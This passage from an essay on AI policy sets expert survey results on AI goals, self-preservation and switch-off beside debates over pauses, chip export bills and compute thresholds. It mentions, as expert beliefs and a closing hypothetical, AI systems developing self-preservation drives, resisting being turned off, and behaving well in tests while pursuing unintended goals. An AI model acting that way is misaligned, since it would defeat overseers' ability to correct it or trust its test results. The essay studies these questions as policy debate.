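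p = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Someone who thinks unintended goals are unlikely but laboratories are careless might choose g = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. That gives p = 0.5, so this person would prefer a halt. Someone who thinks such goals are likely but trusts the laboratories' containment might choose g = 0.8, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. That gives p = 0.42, so this person would prefer safeguards at release.

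### What experts' beliefs about goals predict

Outside the model, beliefs about goals go together with views on risk. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. They also wanted AI to surpass the best human scientists sooner. People in the other cluster expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and favoured more caution.

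However, people often hold one of these beliefs without the other. In the survey, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 per cent agreed with both (37 + 77 − 100). These people are the natural audience for the indifference argument.

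Field also reports average agreement by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Other academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
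| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |

The two professions differ about three times as much on whether people could switch a system off as on whether it will have goals. This fits the idea that goals are only part of the dispute, and that much of it is about what people could do if a system went wrong. But the evidence is thin. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. Field also did not ask about compute controls.

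Expectations about timing also matter. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that very advanced AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, though opinion has probably shifted since. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Such a sceptic could expect AI systems to develop goals eventually but see no reason to limit training runs now.

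### People who break the expected pattern

Amodei and Häggström both fear losing control of AI but disagree about whether to stop developing it, so beliefs about AI's goals do not decide which policy people want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that powerful AI could be built safely. None of these reasons requires AI systems to lack goals.

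In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "still woefully inadequate". Yet he supports the same three chip bills as Amodei, including the Chip Security Act, while admitting that he has not read them in full. Location checks on exported chips would do almost nothing about a misaligned system in California. But both men think the United States has enough of an advantage over China to allow some caution, which gives them a reason to protect that advantage. Their support for the bills therefore depends more on their beliefs about China than on their beliefs about AI systems.

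The two concerns also do not neatly determine which way a threshold should move. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues mainly from misuse but proposes a slowly rising threshold, where a falling one might be expected. Officials would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and raise it if they found none. The proposal is meant to catch a new ability when it first appears, and the article does not address what to do once small models have it too. Someone who wanted to contain the ability after that would need a different threshold, even if they were worried about the same misuse.

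Barnett and the Princeton sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, all expect efficiency gains to make training cheaper, but Barnett takes this as a reason to act soon and the sceptics as a reason to prefer resilience. Amodei is fairly hopeful that defence can keep up with attack, and expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI systems. Häggström could accept that AI will help defenders against hackers and still want a stop, since the defenders would be relying on systems that he thinks nobody can control.

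Some of the fiercest arguments are about trust, and either side could be right whether or not AI systems have goals. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not want AI companies to police themselves, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks distrusts Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason, and accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation, and that licensing does not always lead to regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator. Karpf and the critics of licensing both think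 the industry could gain too much power, but they disagree about whether public rules would prevent that or cause it.

Beliefs about goals probably matter most when people decide how a restriction should end. Suppose two governments halt large training runs after an accident. One thinks the system made an error, and the other suspects it was pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Engineers then change the training, and the new system passes every test for six months. The first government has fairly good grounds for resuming, but the second has much weaker ones because it cannot take good behaviour in tests at face value. It would want evidence from inside the model, which researchers may not be able to supply for years. If the governments had agreed on the halt without discussing their reasons, they might discover this difference only when one wanted to resume training.
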